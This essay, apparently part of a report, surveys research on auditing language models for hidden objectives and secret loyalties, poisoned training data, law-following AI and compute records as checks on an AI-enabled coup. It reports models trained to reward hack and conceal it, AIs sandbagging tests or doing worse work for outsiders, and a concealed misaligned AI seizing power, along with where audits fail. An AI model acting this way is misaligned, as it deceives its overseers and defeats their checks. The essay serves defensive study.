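In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues tested how well people can find a model's hidden goal. They trained a model to exploit flaws in how its training scored it (reward hacking), then trained it to conceal this. Four teams of auditors who did not know the goal tried to find it, and three succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

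Access seems to have mattered. According to Forethought, a team that could only question the model from outside failed, while teams with access to the training data found the goal. Lamerton and Roger add that asking the model about its goal did not work, but tools for finding recognisable concepts in its internal activity could reveal it. Four teams are too few to show how often audits succeed, and a goal of exploiting a scoring system is quite different from loyalty to a person.

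Sheshadri and colleagues ran a much larger test with 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours. One of these was a secret loyalty, in which the model subtly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI investigator examined each model with various tools and made ten guesses at its hidden behaviour. The audit succeeded if any guess was right.

The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs using only ordinary conversation, and in 58% with the best tool, which gave the model many pieces of text to continue. Tools for examining the models' internals helped in some cases but did worse overall than the best tools that worked from the outside. Averaged across all tools, success ranged from 51.3% for the easiest type of model to 22.2% for the hardest, which had undergone stronger training not to confess.

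Allowing ten guesses makes these results look better than those of a real audit would. Every model tested also had something hidden in it, so the test did not measure how often auditors would wrongly flag a model with nothing hidden. But the investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and a stronger model might do better.

Lamerton and Roger's results suggest that auditors should start with the people a model's loyalty might benefit. Knowing what kind of conversation triggered the loyalty did not help auditors who didn't know which politician it favoured. Once they knew the politician, the best test succeeded in five of 30 attempts (17%), so an auditor who made all 30 would have noticed the loyalty. When training had mixed the harmful conversations with many more ordinary ones, no method succeeded more than once in 30 attempts.

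*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* argues that defenders have an advantage because a loyalty must favour somebody specific. At an AI firm, the first suspects would be a few executives, board members and perhaps officials. An auditor could check whether the model treats the chief executive differently from people in similar positions. When Lamerton and Roger made such a comparison, with auditors who already knew what to look for, they found loyal behaviour in 18% of responses about the politician the model was loyal to and in 4% to 8% of responses about four others.

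Auditors cannot try every combination of person and situation, because each takes many conversations to test. They might instead look inside the model for signs that it gives one person special weight when deciding what to do. Forethought warns that such signs may be hard to distinguish from ordinary knowledge about that person, and that a narrow loyalty may leave little trace.

Forethought also notes that loyalties vary in breadth. A model with a narrow loyalty takes a fixed action in response to a fixed trigger, while one with a broad loyalty judges for itself when and how to help. A power grab would probably need a broad loyalty, which current experiments have barely tested.

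Inspecting the training data seems more promising. Lamerton and Roger asked an AI monitor to rate the conversations in random samples of 100. When one conversation in eight was harmful, the monitor was right about five of the seven it rated most worrying. When only one in 32 was harmful, it was right about one of three. A single correct flag would be enough to start an investigation. But at one in 32, a sample of 100 would contain only about three harmful conversations, so if the harmful data were diluted further, inspectors would need much larger samples. Lamerton and Roger also warn that a more sophisticated attacker might prepare data that looks harmless.

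An audit covers only the model the auditors saw, and compute records can help inspectors check that the firm is running that model. Forethought recommends taking a digital fingerprint of each model right after training and checking regularly that the model has not changed. Inspectors could then compare the fingerprint of the model running on each large block of chips with those of the audited models. If audited models accounted for all of the firm's chip-hours, the firm would have no chips left to run an unaudited one.

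Even a perfect audit for secret loyalty could miss a model that openly obeys the chief executive, which is another reason for outsiders to see the rules the firm trains its models to follow.

### AI that refuses to break the law

A firm could also build AI that refuses to help with a power grab. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose AI agents that are loyal to the people they work for, but only within the law. They call agents without this limit "AI henchmen", and want the law to require agents that comply with core parts of constitutional and criminal law in high-stakes settings such as government. Older proposals usually involved translating a few laws into code, but today's AI can read and reason about laws as written.

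O'Keefe and colleagues favour building obedience to the law into the AI because the threat of punishment is sometimes weak, especially when legal immunity protects officials. That threat would also be weak against someone who expected to control the courts after a successful coup.

In the deterrence model, AI that follows the law restores the chance of refusal that was lost when AI replaced human staff. It might refuse more reliably than people would, because a plotter could not just look for the few copies willing to help. But the copies could also all fail together. Forethought notes that someone with plenty of compute could search for a legal argument that persuades the AI, perhaps a loophole that human soldiers would never take seriously.

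The law is also least clear in a constitutional crisis, when it matters most, because different authorities may disagree about who can give orders. An AI that knows only what its owner tells it is easy to mislead. Some actions that help a coup may not even be illegal. Forethought gives the example of inserting a secret loyalty, which it thinks AI systems should refuse to help with even if no law forbids it.

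Laws written for people may not suit AI. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that an action that is harmless when a person does it can be harmful when AI does it at superhuman speed or scale, and that legal concepts such as intent are hard to apply to AI. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) adds that AI may eventually help make and enforce the laws that govern it. An owner could use his AI to get a law changed, and AI that follows the law would then obey the new one.

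The owner might also remove the restriction or use one of the helpful-only models that firms already keep. Forethought suggests requiring several people's permission to use such models, logging all use, or not training them at all. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, want governments to give agents government power only after verifying that they will obey the law even when told not to. Verification has the same difficulties as auditing, because a secretly loyal model might follow the law in every test.

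Forethought also proposes AI that alerts independent people when someone asks it for help with a coup. Such alerts could reveal a project's purpose, which compute records cannot. But if a firm's AI handled a billion conversations a day and wrongly flagged one in a million, it would send 1,000 false alerts daily. The idea would work better for the firm's most powerful internal models, which have far fewer users.

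### Rivals and shared access

If several firms had equally capable AI, each could help check the others. Forethought thinks a small group would still find it hard to take over a country if everyone had access to similar capabilities. Rivals could build defences against a hostile firm's AI and lend auditors systems strong enough to examine it.

A rival that seems close behind may still be too weak to help restrain the leader. Davidson estimated a 40% chance that better software alone would bring three years of progress, at the recent pace, in the first four months after AI fully automates AI research. A firm four months behind could then face a three-year gap in ability. This is one researcher's forecast, but the possibility means that counting firms near the frontier is not enough. Compute records would show which rivals had the chips to catch up. They could also reveal a leader buying chips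 to extend its advantage, but not a leader lobbying for restrictions on its competitors or sabotaging their work.

Rivals have no legal authority to intervene and might not want to. They could even join the plot in return for a share of the power. A balance among three owners of obedient AI would be safer than one owner with no rivals, but the public would still depend on the three continuing to oppose one another.

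Firms could reduce that dependence by giving other people access to their strongest systems. Forethought recommends sharing each ability differently, because giving everyone a dangerous system would help terrorists and hostile states:

- Strategic advice: usually the public, or at least employees, auditors, all political parties and foreign governments.
- Finding weaknesses in software: first the people who secure critical systems, with several parties watching how they use it.
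- AI research: the firm's employees and its auditors.
- Weapons design: few users, with oversight by several government bodies.

In 2026 Anthropic gave companies including Apple and JP Morgan Chase access to its Mythos model to strengthen their defences. But Anthropic chose the companies itself, and an owner planning a power grab could use the same discretion to leave out anyone likely to resist him.

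He could also share a weaker system than the one he uses. Forethought warns that a secretly loyal AI could help its master fully while deliberately doing worse work for everybody else. Even an identical model would be of limited use to people with few chips to run it on. A legislative committee with ten copies could do far less than a chief executive with 20,000. Compute records are well suited to exposing this kind of inequality.

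### Acting before the evidence is complete

The chance of stopping a project usually falls as the owner's lead grows, while the chance of having detected it rises. A government that waits for better evidence may therefore lose more than it gains. The table illustrates this with invented numbers for a four-month project.

| Months since the start | Chance of detection by then | Chance that a response still works | Chance of stopping the project |
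|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.26 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.18 |

In this example, the best time to act is after two months, when the government would still miss 40% of plots. If better monitoring raised the chance of detection after one month from 0.45 to 0.75, the chance of stopping the project at that point would rise from 0.29 to 0.49. The same improvement would help much less in the fourth month, when few responses still work.

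Acting early also means acting on more false alarms, so the first steps should be easy to reverse. A regulator could freeze one unexplained block of chips for a week or require the firm to give auditors the same model its chief executive uses. Either step would do little harm to an innocent firm but would delay a guilty one or end its exclusive access to the model.

### Where visibility restrains least

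Visibility does little against an owner who gains power openly and legally. Forethought describes how an AI company might simply outgrow the state. Suppose the company produces 5% of a country's output and grows by 50% a year, while the rest of the economy grows by 3%. It would produce more than half of the total in just under eight years:

(0.05 ÷ 0.95) × (1.5 ÷ 1.03)^7.8 ≈ 1

No company of that size has grown so fast for so long, and the calculation assumes that nobody intervenes. But the company would not need to hide chips or break the law. A monopoly is legal in the United States if the firm does not behave anti-competitively, and complex antitrust cases often take years. In one of Forethought's scenarios, the government finally tries to break up such a company, and the chief executive orders his robots to manufacture an army of small drones. Compute records would have shown the company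 growing, but not when it changed from an ordinary business into a threat. The records would be more useful if the law limited in advance how much of the country's compute one firm could control.

If the firm is working with the government, the officials who receive a warning may be part of the plan, and better detection hardly matters if they are very unlikely to act on it. Forethought counts heads of state among the most likely leaders of an AI-enabled coup, and warns that a government could merge the country's leading AI developers into one national project. That would remove the domestic rivals and might make compute records military secrets. The legislature, the courts and allied countries would offer some protection if they also received the reports and still had the power to resist.

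Visibility also comes too late if the owner's lead is already too large for anyone to contest. Outsiders may not know that this has happened, because the owner could have his AI deliberately do badly on tests, and a chip register would not reveal a lead that came from better software.

### Whether the AI would really obey

An owner might be wrong about his AI's obedience. Forethought considers a case in which developers unknowingly fail to give an AI the goals they intended, and the AI conceals this. An owner could use that AI to carry out a coup, which might succeed until the AI seized power for itself. The danger comes mainly from an AI that appears loyal, because an owner would be less likely to trust one that was obviously disobedient.

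A secret power grab could make this outcome more likely. The owner would exclude the colleagues and auditors best placed to notice a problem. He might also hurry, remove safeguards and give the AI control of weapons. If he also trained the AI to hide its loyalty from others, he might find it harder to tell what it was hiding from him. Forethought considers a secret loyalty closely analogous to an AI's own hidden goals, except that someone creates the loyalty on purpose.

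Someone whose plan depends entirely on an AI's obedience has good reason to test it thoroughly. Better methods for making AI obey would reduce the risk that it betrays its owner, but they would also make it more useful for a coup. Audits for hidden goals help against both betrayal and coups, since the same methods might reveal a loyalty to the chief executive or a goal that nobody intended.

The risk that his AI will betray him should deter an owner from attempting a coup, because he could lose everything to the AI. But the risk will deter him only if he takes it seriously, and an AI that meant to betray him would try to reassure him. An outside auditor who found signs of deception in the firm's AI could therefore make a coup less likely just by telling the owner.
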